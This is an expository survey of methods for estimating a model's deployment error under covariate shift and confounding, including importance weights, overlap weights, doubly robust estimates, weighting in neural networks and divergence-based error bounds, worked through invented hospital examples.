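Weighting can still work when the weights have an infinite second moment. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting the necessary and sufficient number of records is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight in the deployment population. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of rare-event simulation, explains that the logarithm dampens the rare, very large weights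 that dominate a second moment, so KL can be finite when the second moment is not. The guarantee based on KL is weaker, because part of the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size.

For the hospital, exp(KL) is 1.7, so 1,000 records are far above the threshold. For the normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 10, exp(KL) is about 3 × 10²⁰, so no realistic amount of data would make weighting work, even though the training population contains every possible value.

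### Clipping and normalising

The common remedy for large weights is to clip them, which means replacing every weight above some cap by the cap. Suppose the hospital caps its weights at 2 and divides by their new total. The 900 severe patients keep a combined weight of 500, while the 100 mild patients fall from 500 to 200. The estimated error becomes

(50 + 50 × 2) / 700 = 21%

instead of 30%. The approximate effective sample size doubles, from 360 to 723, but the estimate is now for the wrong population. It would be correct if 29% of deployment patients were mild cases.

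By a large-sample approximation, the clipped estimate would on average be closer to the truth than the unclipped one only if the hospital had fewer than about 60 treated patients. With 1,000, its bias of nine points far outweighs the gain in precision.

In Cortes and colleagues' experiment with clusters, at the easier ratio of 0.75, clipping had no effect until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights reflect real differences between the populations than when they come from errors in estimating the weights. They had more success with a method that sorts the records by weight, divides them into groups and gives each record its group's average weight. Using many small groups barely changes the weights, while using a single group is equivalent to not weighting at all. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation,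 which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. With the averaged weights, the error fell faster with sample size than it did with the original weights.

Normalising, or dividing by the total weight, also helps without any clipping. In the hospital's records the weights average 1, so normalising changes nothing. But suppose that by chance a sample of 1,000 treated patients had only 80 mild cases, with the usual recovery rates. The unnormalised error would be 25.1% and the normalised error 27.6%, which is closer to 30%. Normalising also prevents the error from exceeding 100%.

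The drawback of normalising the weights is that the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Cortes and colleagues prove that normalised and unnormalised weights are close with high probability if the second moment is finite. Normalising does not make the estimate reliable when the deployment population lies far from the training sample. If it lies far enough away, every unnormalised weight is close to zero, so both an event and its opposite appear to have almost no chance of happening. After normalising, the probabilities add up to 1 again, but one record supplies most of the total.

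### Overlap weights

*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) introduced overlap weights, which cannot become extreme because they always lie between 0 and 1. Each patient's weight is the probability of getting the opposite treatment, which is 1 − e(x) for a treated patient and e(x) for an untreated one. Patients count most when they could easily have received either treatment and least when their treatment was almost certain.

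Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, argue that these undecided cases are the most informative ones for a treatment decision. But they say that overlap weighting estimates the effect of treatment among such patients, which can differ from the effect in the whole population when overlap is poor and some patients benefit much more than others. They advise analysts who find a large difference to consider which group they care about.

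For deployment error, the target population is already fixed, because the hospital wants the error over everyone it will treat. Overlap weights happen to give the right answer in the hospital's own records because they are 0.1 for severe patients and 0.9 for mild ones, the same one-to-nine ratio as 0.56 to 5. But if the doctors had treated 90% of severe patients and 50% of mild ones, the overlap weights would be 0.1 and 0.5, mild cases would make up 74% of the weighted group, and the crude rule's estimated error would be 39% instead of 30%.

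The precision advantage of overlap weights does not carry over either. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* proves that, under mild conditions, they give the smallest large-sample variance within a broad class of weights for comparing treated and untreated patients, but the hospital needs an average over treated patients only. In the example with rates of 90% and 50%, the usual formula gives the 1,400 treated patients an effective sample size of 863 with overlap weights and 1,286 with ordinary importance weights.

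### Why overlap gets harder with many variables

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more variables usually makes ignorability more plausible, because the variables are more likely to include every confounder. But they also make treatment more predictable, which weakens overlap by pushing propensities towards 0 and 1.

Small differences are enough if there are many of them. Suppose half of the patients receive the treatment, and each recorded variable is a yes-or-no characteristic found in 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients. Suppose also that the characteristics are independent of one another within each group. The expected second moment of the weights then gives these effective sample sizes for 1,000 treated patients:

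| Number of variables | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960 |
| 10 | 521 |
| 20 | 161 |
| 30 | 38 |
| 40 | 8 |

No single variable in this example would worry an analyst who checked them one by one.

To guarantee that their error shrinks at the normal rate of n^(−1/2), weighting methods usually need the stronger assumption of strict overlap, which means that every propensity lies between some η and 1 − η. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this assumption limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ overall. If half of the patients are treated, η is 0.1, and the variables are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the groups' averages can differ by at most 2.7/√p standard deviations per variable, averaged over p variables. This limit is 0.27 for 100 variables and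 0.027 for 10,000. An analyst who assumes strict overlap with thousands of unrelated variables is therefore assuming that treatment was almost random with respect to most of them.

Their results also suggest checking for strict overlap by training a classifier to predict who received the treatment. Under strict overlap, no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η. If one reaches 97% accuracy on new patients, some patients must have propensities below 3% or above 97%.

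Analysts often respond by trimming, or dropping patients with extreme propensities. Like clipping, this changes the population that the estimate describes, and it can also discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of patients with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier of treatment, divided by η. If that classifier is right for 99% of patients, trimming to propensities between 10% and 90% leaves at most a tenth of the patients.

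The restrictions are milder when the variables are strongly correlated, or when treatment depends on only a few of them. Leaving out variables that influence treatment but have no other connection to the outcome also helps. Including a doctor's personal preference for a drug, for example, makes propensities more extreme without removing any confounding.

### When the propensities are unknown

The weights so far have been exact, but in practice hospitals have to estimate propensities, although an advertising company that designed its own system for choosing ads may know them. Johansson and colleagues warn that small mistakes matter most when a propensity is close to zero. Estimating a true propensity of 10% as 11% lowers the weight from 5 to 4.5, while estimating a true propensity of 1% as 2% lowers it from 50 to 25. In the hospital with treatment rates of 99% and 1%, this second mistake,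 made about mild patients, would reduce the unnormalised weighted error from 30% to 17.5%. With imperfect weights, the remaining error depends on how much the weighted patients still differ from the deployment population.

Analysts can also estimate the weights directly by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, the weight is the estimated probability that an input came from deployment divided by the estimated probability that it came from training. This requires only unlabeled inputs from both populations. The hospital has these, since it knows the severity of every patient, treated or not.

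*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for weights that have no maximum. The method first compares the deployment population with a mixture of the training and deployment populations. A half-and-half mixture gives a relative weight of w / (0.5w + 0.5), where w is the ordinary weight. The relative weight never exceeds 2 and is easier to estimate. The method then caps it just below its maximum and converts it back into an ordinary weight. The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. For example, a relative weight of 1.96 corresponds to an ordinary weight of 49, and one of 1.99 corresponds to 199.

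Their theory indicates how much harder it is to learn weights than to use them. To learn the outcome at nearly the best possible rate across all the cases they consider, the number of unlabeled inputs must grow as a power of the number of labeled records. The power is 2 for the least smooth relative weights the theory allows and gets closer to 1 as the weights become smoother. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labeled records could require a million unlabeled inputs from each population in the least smooth case.

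### Combining weights with a model of the loss

The analyst can also estimate deployment error by modeling the loss for each kind of patient from the treated records, then averaging the predictions over all patients. For the crude rule, the correct predictions are 10% for severe and 50% for mild patients, which average 30%. This approach needs no propensities, but it fails if the loss model is wrong.

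A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. With ĥ for the predicted loss and ê for the estimated propensity, Boyer and colleagues average the following quantity over all patients:

ĥ(X) + (T / ê(X)) × (L − ĥ(X))

The first part is the loss model's prediction. The second part corrects that prediction using the model's weighted errors among treated patients, and is zero for untreated patients. The table shows estimates of the hospital's deployment error when the loss model, the weights, or both are wrong.

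| Estimated propensities | Predicted losses | Weights alone | Loss model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14% for everyone | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% for everyone | Correct | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% for everyone | 14% for everyone | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 20% for mild, not 10% | 40% for mild, not 50% | 17.5% | 25% | 27.5% |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either the weights or the loss model is correct. In the last row both are somewhat wrong, and their errors are multiplied together. The weight for mild patients is half what it should be, and the loss model alone is five points too low, so the doubly robust estimate is 2.5 points too low. In the third row both the weights and the loss model ignore severity, so combining them doesn't improve the estimate.

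Boyer and colleagues tested these methods in 10,000 simulated datasets where the true mean squared error was 0.211. The ordinary test error averaged 0.207. Weighting with a misspecified propensity model averaged 0.221, which was further from the truth than the uncorrected error. The doubly robust estimate averaged 0.212 with the same misspecified propensity model and 0.211 when only the loss model was misspecified. With a correct propensity model, weighting was also close to the truth on average, but its standard deviation was almost three times that of the ordinary test error. In their data on statins and heart disease, weighting gave the highest of the three corrected errors, with a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.006 for the doubly robust estimate.

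Weights can also go into training, so that a model tries harder on the kinds of patients who will be more common in deployment, although a model flexible enough to fit every record perfectly has no reason to respond to them. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analysed a doubly robust version of weighted training. It starts with estimated weights ŵ and a preliminary model g that predicts the outcome. It then chooses the final model f to minimise

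average over training records of ŵ(x) × [ (y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))² ] + average over deployment inputs of (g(x) − f(x))²

The last term penalizes disagreement between f and g on deployment inputs, where no outcomes are available. The first term uses the training outcomes to correct for g's errors.

Lee and Ma bound the excess risk, which is the deployment risk of f minus that of the best model available. The bound is four times the product of the error in ŵ and the error in g, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the flexibility of the models. Both errors are root mean squares in the training population. If each error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2). Bounds for ordinary weighting typically depend on the error in the weights alone. The theorem assumes that the average outcome for given inputs is the same in both populations, that the class of models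 contains the true relationship, and that the estimated weights are bounded.

For models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma state the stronger result that the excess risk falls as 1/n however inaccurate ŵ and g are. This cannot be right when both stay wrong as n grows. Suppose the hospital gives every treated patient a weight of 1 and uses a preliminary prediction of 14% for everyone. Even with unlimited records, the method then predicts recovery rates of 6.8% for severe patients and 21.2% for mild ones, when the true rates are 10% and 50%. The excess risk settles at 0.042 instead of falling to zero.

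The product bound is consistent with this example, but it is far too loose to guarantee a particular model's accuracy. With 1,000 treated patients, 2,000 deployment inputs and weights of at most 5, one of the bound's sample-size terms is about 11 at 95% confidence, while the squared error of a predicted probability cannot exceed 1.

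## When a flexible model makes the weights irrelevant

Weighting does not always change what a model learns. If the hospital fits a model that predicts a single recovery rate for all treated patients, the best-fitting rate is 14% without weights and 30% with them. A model with a separate rate for each level of severity learns 10% and 50% either way, because weights only change how much the two groups count relative to each other, and this model fits each group separately. The hospital still needs weights to measure the model's deployment error.

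*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that the best weights in large samples depend on whether the model class is misspecified, meaning that no model in it matches the true relation between inputs and outcome. Importance weights are best if the class is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is not. In samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these extremes.

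### A straight line through a curve

Suppose another hospital grades severity as 0, 1 or 2 and wants to predict how many days treated patients will stay. It fits a straight line by least squares, with and without weights. The figures are again invented.

| Severity | Share in training | Share in deployment | Weight | Average stay | Line without weights | Line with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
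| 0 | 10% | 60% | 6 | 12 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 13 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 1/6 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |

The average stay rises by one day and then by three, so no straight line fits all three averages. The unweighted line fits the severe patients best because they supply most of the records, while the weighted line fits the mild ones best. In deployment, the mean squared distance between the line and the true averages is 0.47 without weights and 0.16 with them. In the training population, it is 0.16 without weights and 0.47 with them, so the unweighted line would score better on an ordinary test set despite being worse in deployment.

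If the hospital adds a squared term, the model becomes a curve that can pass through all three averages, so both weightings give the same curve.

### When the model is correctly specified

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, gives a short proof that a correct model doesn't need weights. The model predicts a probability distribution for the outcome and is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means minimising a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For every input, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss, because the expected loss of any other distribution is higher by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimise the average loss over any mix of inputs.

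This proof concerns unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a bound for n training records. With d parameters and probability at least 1 − 2δ, unweighted maximum likelihood satisfies

excess deployment risk ≤ c × Tr(I_deploy I_train⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

Here c is a constant, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data from a population determine the parameters. The inverse of I_train represents the uncertainty that the training records leave, and I_deploy represents how much that uncertainty increases prediction error in deployment. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method, weighted or not, can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

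Suppose the average stays in the second hospital did lie on a straight line. The trace would then be 4.2, so fitting the unweighted line would add about 4.2σ²/n to the squared error in deployment, where σ² is the variance in stay among patients with the same severity. Fitting the weighted line would add about 6.2σ²/n, so it would need almost 50% more records to reach the same precision.

The bound doesn't require a limit on the weights. In the earlier example of two normal populations with standard deviations of 1 and 10, no realistic amount of data would make weighting work. But if the outcome is proportional to the input plus noise of constant variance, unweighted least squares on 1,000 records has an expected squared error in deployment only about 10% above the noise variance. This works because the model is assumed to hold far outside the range of most training records.

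The theorem also requires the loss to have a unique minimum and bounded third derivatives, its slope and curvature to stabilize as records accumulate, and the sample to exceed a threshold. For logistic regression, the proven threshold grows as the fourth power of the number of inputs, though Ge and colleagues say it may be larger than necessary. They also show that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the model is misspecified. Their bound for the weighted version requires bounded weights, and they prove it optimal only for specially constructed cases.

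Large modern models may be close to correctly specified, as some argue, but many different parameter settings of a large network can fit the data equally well, so the condition that the minimum be unique generally fails.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression fits much more flexible curves than a model with a few parameters. It searches a large space of functions, each with a norm that measures how rough it is. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

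average squared error + λ × (norm of f)²

where λ controls the penalty on roughness. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true function belongs to this space, that the kernel is bounded and that the noise has light tails. If no weight exceeds B, the unweighted method's squared error in deployment is at most of order

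(σ² B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

where a larger α means a space of smoother functions. Covariate shift thus has the same effect on the bound as dividing the number of records by B. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm. The analyst needs to know B but not the individual weights.

However, the analyst has to account for the shift when choosing λ. The best λ shrinks as B grows, and with α = 1, an eightfold increase in B halves it. A common alternative sets a fixed limit on the norm instead of penalising it. The two approaches have equally good guarantees without covariate shift, but the fixed limit can fail with it. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which B grows as n^(2/3) and the error of the penalised fit shrinks as n^(−2/9), but the error of the fit with a fixed limit doesn't shrink.

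When the weights have no maximum but their second moment is at most V², Ma and colleagues use weights again and cap them at √(nV²). With an extra condition on the kernel, this gives nearly the same rate, with V² in place of B. For the first hospital, the cap would be about 53 and the largest weight is 5, so no weight would be capped. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends these results to other losses, including those for classification.

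### Why a network can ignore its weights

A large neural network can often classify every training record correctly, and weights then lose their effect for another reason. Let a record's margin m be the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a record with a large margin has a loss of about e^(−m). This loss is never zero, so training can keep reducing it by making all the margins larger, even after every record is classified correctly.

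Suppose one record has a margin of 2 and a weight of 1, and another has a margin of 3 and a weight of 5. Their losses are e^(−2) = 0.14 and 5e^(−3) = 0.25, so the second record has more influence. Once training has multiplied both margins by ten, the losses are e^(−20) and 5e^(−30), and the first loss is about 4,400 times as large as the second. A weight of 5 is equivalent to subtracting ln 5 = 1.6 from the margin, which matters less as margins grow. Eventually only the records nearest the boundary affect its position, and a linear classifier approaches the max-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest records on either side.

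*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument that applies when the weights are whole numbers. Giving a record a weight of 5 is the same as including it five times, and adding copies of a point does not move the max-margin boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the result for linear classifiers and analyse neural networks under further conditions. Their bound on the linear classifier's distance from the max-margin solution shrinks only as 1/log t after t training steps, so halving it from its value at 1,000 steps would take a million steps. The weights can affect the model throughout that time. The paper also shows that the weights permanently affect how the classifier fits any part of the data it cannot separate. Severity alone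 cannot separate the first hospital's records, because some severe patients recovered and others did not. If the records also had hundreds of laboratory values per patient, a network could probably separate them all.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed the effect in experiments. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison favours the weighted models, because each was a majority vote of nine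 runs, but the weights clearly made little difference.

The same thing happened when 5% of the training images were deliberately mislabelled, and when the language model BERT was trained to recognise paraphrases. But BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers typically train it for three or four, so weights can still matter in ordinary use.

### Making the weights count

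Stopping training early is one way to keep the effect of weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by step 70. These results are for the training images, so they show how fast the network learned but not how well it would do on new images.

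A simplified mathematical model explains the pattern. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes about √R times as long to learn the distinctions among rare classes as among common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the learning times equal. The final model is the same with or without weights.

Penalising large parameters also helps, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, such a penalty restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They object that the weights' influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how the populations differ.

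Wang and colleagues instead change the loss so that it falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m. In the two-record example, the losses become 1/2 and 5/3, then fall to 1/20 and 5/30 when both margins grow tenfold. Their ratio does not change, so the weight keeps its influence. For one kind of imbalanced data, they prove that the test error of this method approaches zero as the dataset and the number of inputs grow together, while the max-margin classifier's error can stay above 1/8.

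Their theorem requires cubing the usual importance weight, so a tenfold imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000. With cubed weights, the training loss no longer estimates deployment loss, so the developer needs ordinary weights to evaluate the model. In tests on cat and dog photographs and on celebrity portraits, models trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than models trained with weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses.

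Discarding records from the overrepresented group is a simpler option, and it worked well in both sets of experiments. For the first hospital, it would mean keeping only 100 of the 900 severe treated patients. Another option is to retrain only a network's last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting for last layers with too few parameters to fit every record, where weights still matter.

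### Weighting in a learned space

Weights also become less useful when they depend on many inputs unrelated to the outcome. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train a network to compress the inputs into a few features, then use only those features to estimate the weights and train a weighted classifier. If the distribution of patients' postcodes changes between training and deployment but postcode does not affect recovery, the features can omit postcode, and the weights will then not vary with it.

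The method assumes that the features are sufficient, meaning that the inputs carry no further information about the outcome once the features are known, and that outcomes depend on the features in the same way in both populations. With bounded weights and smooth functions, the bound on excess risk improves from n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of records, p the number of inputs, d the number of features and β the smoothness. If β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as many records with five features, compared with about 134 million times as many with 50 inputs and no features.

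On six synthetic and real datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four versions Jiao and colleagues compared. But the network learns the features from training outcomes and may drop something that matters in deployment, such as severity. Their general bound includes a term for this lost information.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, study networks trained on several sources with the same average outcome for given inputs. They assume that very large weights are rare and that the true function is built from smooth functions of at most K variables each. With capped weights, the squared error in deployment is of order N^(−2p/(2p+K)), apart from logarithms, where p is now the smoothness and

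N = Σ (records from source j) / ((1 + shift of source j) × noise variance of source j)

They also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate. The exponent depends on K rather than on the total number of inputs. Two sources with 1,000 records each, noise variance 1 and shifts of 0 and 3 would together give N = 1,250. The optimal method needs the true weights and noise levels, but a second method that estimates them can reach the same rate under further assumptions. Both methods limit the size of the network according to the amount of data, so these results do not contradict the finding that the effect of the weights fades in networks that fit every record.

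### Weighting, enlarging the model, or both

The second hospital can use weights, replace the line with a curve, or do both. It can also soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, such as one half, which takes their square roots. The table gives the approximate squared error in deployment, excluding noise, assuming that lengths of stay have a standard deviation of five days among patients with the same severity. The approximation is least accurate for 50 records.

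| Model | 50 records | 200 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, no weights | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Line, square-root weights | 2.68 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Line, full weights | 3.24 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Curve, with or without weights | 3.58 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

With very few records, the simplest method is best because noise causes most of the error. Square-root weights are best with about 70 to 260 records, and the curve is best with more. Weighting the curve makes no difference in this example because the curve has a separate parameter for each level of severity.

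In practice the hospital would not know the true averages, so it could not calculate this table. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proposes fitting the same linear model with several powers of the weights and averaging the predictions, using the data to decide how much each fit counts. The paper proves that when the model is misspecified, the result in large samples is about as good as the best possible average of those fits. When the model is correct, a penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit. In simulations and on one real dataset, the method often predicted better than rules that select a single power.

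If the data can support a richer model, using one is usually the first thing to try. Weights remain useful for whatever that model still cannot represent. A network that can fit every training record needs both weights and a method that preserves their effect, such as early stopping. Wang and colleagues used weighted accuracy on held-out records to choose when to stop training, a method that also suits models trained without weights.

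Neither weights nor a larger model can make up for a lack of overlap. Fang, Lu and colleagues give an example in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. The points lie in four squares, but the training data cover only two, and the labels in the other two follow the opposite pattern. A weighted classifier that extends the training pattern is right only half the time.

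None of these methods corrects for a hidden confounder. If the first hospital's records omit severity, weighting does not help, and a larger model trained on more records would only estimate the misleading 14% more precisely.

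## Bounding deployment error by the distance between the populations

If the records omit severity, the hospital cannot correct the measured error of 14%, but it can still put an upper bound on the deployment error. Most such bounds add a margin to the training error. The margin depends on how much the two populations differ and on what the analyst assumes about the model's losses.

### A bound that assumes nothing

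The recovery totals alone limit the deployment error of the crude rule, that no treated patient will recover, to 57%, since its error on the untreated patients cannot exceed 100%. In general, for any loss between 0 and M,

deployment risk ≤ P(T = 1) × training risk + P(T = 0) × M

In *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung and Kang (2026) credit Manski (1990) with early bounds that use the most extreme values an outcome can take.

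This bound holds even when there are hidden confounders and no overlap. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 59% around the 57% bound. More records would narrow that interval but wouldn't lower the bound, whereas treating a larger share of patients would. With the same 14% training error, the bound would be 23% if doctors had treated nine in ten patients and 91% if they had treated one in ten.

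The upper bound of 57% cannot be reduced without further information. The records are consistent with a hospital where all 1,000 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, and at that hospital the rule's error would be 57%. Getting a lower figure from the same records requires an assumption that excludes this case.

For a model that predicts probabilities, the worst possible loss depends on the prediction. Suppose the model gives every treated patient a 14% chance of recovery. Its mean squared error is 0.120 in training, and its squared error for any one patient cannot exceed 0.86², or 0.74. The bound is 0.43, while the true deployment error is 0.236. For an outcome with no maximum, such as length of stay, the worst possible loss is unlimited, so the bound is infinite.

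### The chi-squared bound

Csillag and colleagues derive a margin from the true propensities, including the influence of hidden confounders. Let U stand for the hidden confounders, so that ignorability holds given both X and U. The ratio

r = P(T = 1 | X, U) / P(T = 1)

measures how overrepresented each kind of patient is among the treated. In the hospital it is 1.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. Its average over all patients is 1, so

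training risk − deployment risk = E[ (r − 1) × L ] = E[ (r − 1) × (L − E[L]) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. This gives

| training risk − deployment risk | ≤ √E[ (r − 1)² ] × √Var(L)

The first factor is the square root of the chi-squared divergence and the second is the standard deviation of the loss, both taken over the deployment population. For the hospital, r − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, so the divergence is 0.64 and its root is 0.8. The divergence of 1.78 in the discussion of importance weights is different because it was computed in the other direction, by averaging (1/r − 1)² over treated patients.

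The standard deviation can refer to individual losses or to the average loss for each kind of patient, since both have the same mean. The crude rule's average loss is 10% for severe patients and 50% for mild ones, which gives a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in deployment. The margin is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, so the bound is 14% + 16% = 30%, which equals the true error. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when its two factors are proportional, as they always are with only two kinds of patient.

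However, the hospital can only get this figure if it knows how much the average loss varies between severe and mild patients, and in that case it could average the 10% and the 50% directly. If it knows only that losses lie between 0 and 1, it has to allow for a standard deviation as high as 0.5. The margin is then 40 points and the bound is 54%, only slightly below the 57% bound that required no assumptions.

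The hospital cannot safely use the spread of losses among treated patients instead. Because 90% of them are severe cases, the standard deviation of the average loss is only 12 points, and the bound would be 14% + 0.8 × 12% = 24%, which is below the true error. To use this spread, the hospital has to apply the inequality in the other direction, with the divergence of 1.78. The bound is then 14% + 1.33 × 12% = 30%, which again equals the true error. But the divergence in this direction depends on inverse propensities, so unlike the version with r, it can be infinite when overlap fails.

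Csillag and colleagues write the margin in a slightly different form, which holds for every positive λ:

λ × divergence + Var(L) / (4λ)

The best λ is half the standard deviation of the loss divided by the square root of the divergence, which gives the product above. Earlier bounds effectively set λ to 1, which makes the margin depend on the units of the loss. With λ at 1 and losses between 0 and 1, the hospital's worst-case margin would be 70 points instead of 40. If the hospital measured the same losses in percentage points, the margin would be 626 points.

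The bound also covers weighted records. The weighted error replaces the training error, and w × r replaces r. With correct weights and no hidden confounder, w × r is 1 for everyone and the margin disappears. If a hidden confounder remains, the divergence is

E[ ( P(T = 1 | X, U) / P(T = 1 | X) − 1 )² ]

Suppose the records include severity but not frailty, and half of the patients at each level of severity are frail. Among severe cases, doctors treat 85% of frail patients and 95% of robust ones. Among mild cases, they treat 5% of frail patients and 15% of robust ones. At both levels of severity, frailty shifts the propensity five points from its average, which is a relative change of 50% for mild patients and about 6% for severe ones. The divergence is 0.13, nearly all from mild patients. The weighted error is 30% and the worst-case margin is 18 points, so the bound is 48%. To calculate the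 bound, the hospital would need to know how much frailty influenced the doctors, or assume a limit on that influence, as sensitivity analysis does.

### Integral probability metrics

Johansson and colleagues measure the distance between the groups with an integral probability metric (IPM). An IPM is the largest difference between two populations' averages over a chosen class of functions:

IPM(p, q) = max over g in the class of | E_p[g] − E_q[g] |

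They apply it to the error on untreated patients, the part of deployment risk that nobody observed. Let B be a constant such that the model's average loss for each kind of patient, divided by B, belongs to the class. The untreated patients' error can then exceed the treated patients' error by at most B times the IPM between the groups. It follows that

deployment risk ≤ training risk + P(T = 0) × B × IPM(untreated, treated)

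The choice of class is an assumption about how the loss varies between patients. The weakest assumption allows every function with values between 0 and 1. For the hospital, the IPM is then the difference between 90% and 10% severe cases, or 0.8, and the bound is 14% + 0.5 × 0.8 = 54%. The chi-squared bound with worst-case variance also gave 54%, but the two can differ. Suppose a hospital never treats 5% of its patients and decides whether to treat each of the others by tossing a coin. Leaving out 5% of patients cannot change an error rate by more than five points. The IPM margin is exactly five points, while the worst-case chi-squared margin is 11 points.

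A stronger assumption is that similar patients have similar losses. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. The corresponding IPM is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance needed to move one population onto the other. If mild and severe cases are one unit apart and their average losses are assumed to differ by at most 40 points, the bound is 14% + 0.5 × 40% × 0.8 = 30%. This equals the true error because the true difference is 40 points. If the hospital had assumed a limit of 20 points, the bound would have been 22%, which is below the true error.

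The third class comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two patients are, and its IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). B is the norm of the loss function, and rougher functions have larger norms. With a Gaussian kernel whose width equals the distance between mild and severe cases, the MMD is 0.71, the norm is 0.56 and the bound is 34%. With a very narrow kernel, mild and severe cases have almost no similarity, and the bound is 43%. The MMD is easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance because the number of records it requires does not grow with the number of variables.

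If severity is recorded and overlap holds, the hospital can estimate how the loss varies, but it can also correct the error by weighting. The IPM bound is more useful without overlap. Suppose the doctors had treated all 1,000 severe patients and no mild ones. The training error would be 10%, mild patients would have no importance weights, and the 40-point limit would give a bound of 10% + 0.5 × 40% × 1 = 30%. But the 40 points would have to come from medical knowledge, because the hospital would have no data on how mild patients respond to treatment.

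#### Adding weights

Weights can reduce the IPM by making the treated patients resemble the untreated ones. The general bound is

deployment risk ≤ weighted error + P(T = 0) × B × IPM(untreated, weighted treated)

If w(x) is the weight in the IPM, the weight in the error is P(T = 1) + P(T = 0) × w(x). To match the untreated group exactly, w must be 1/9 for severe patients and 9 for mild ones. The weights in the error are then 0.56 and 5, the same importance weights as before. The IPM is zero for any class of functions, and the bound equals the true deployment error of 30%.

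Weaker weights are a compromise. If the hospital weights the treated patients so that half of them, instead of 90%, are mild cases, the weights in the error are 0.78 and 3. The weighted error is 22%, the IPM for functions between 0 and 1 is 0.4, and the bound is 42%. The approximate effective sample size is 692, compared with 360 for full weights. Johansson and colleagues point out that when data are limited and the groups are far apart, such biased weights can give a lower bound than correct ones.

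#### What the recorded variables leave out

The IPM bound calculated from the records fails if they omit a confounder. Without the severity column, the treated and untreated patients look identical, so every IPM between them is zero and the bound is 14%, less than half the true error. The inequality is still correct for losses measured against potential outcomes, but the hospital needs ignorability to calculate its right-hand side from the records.

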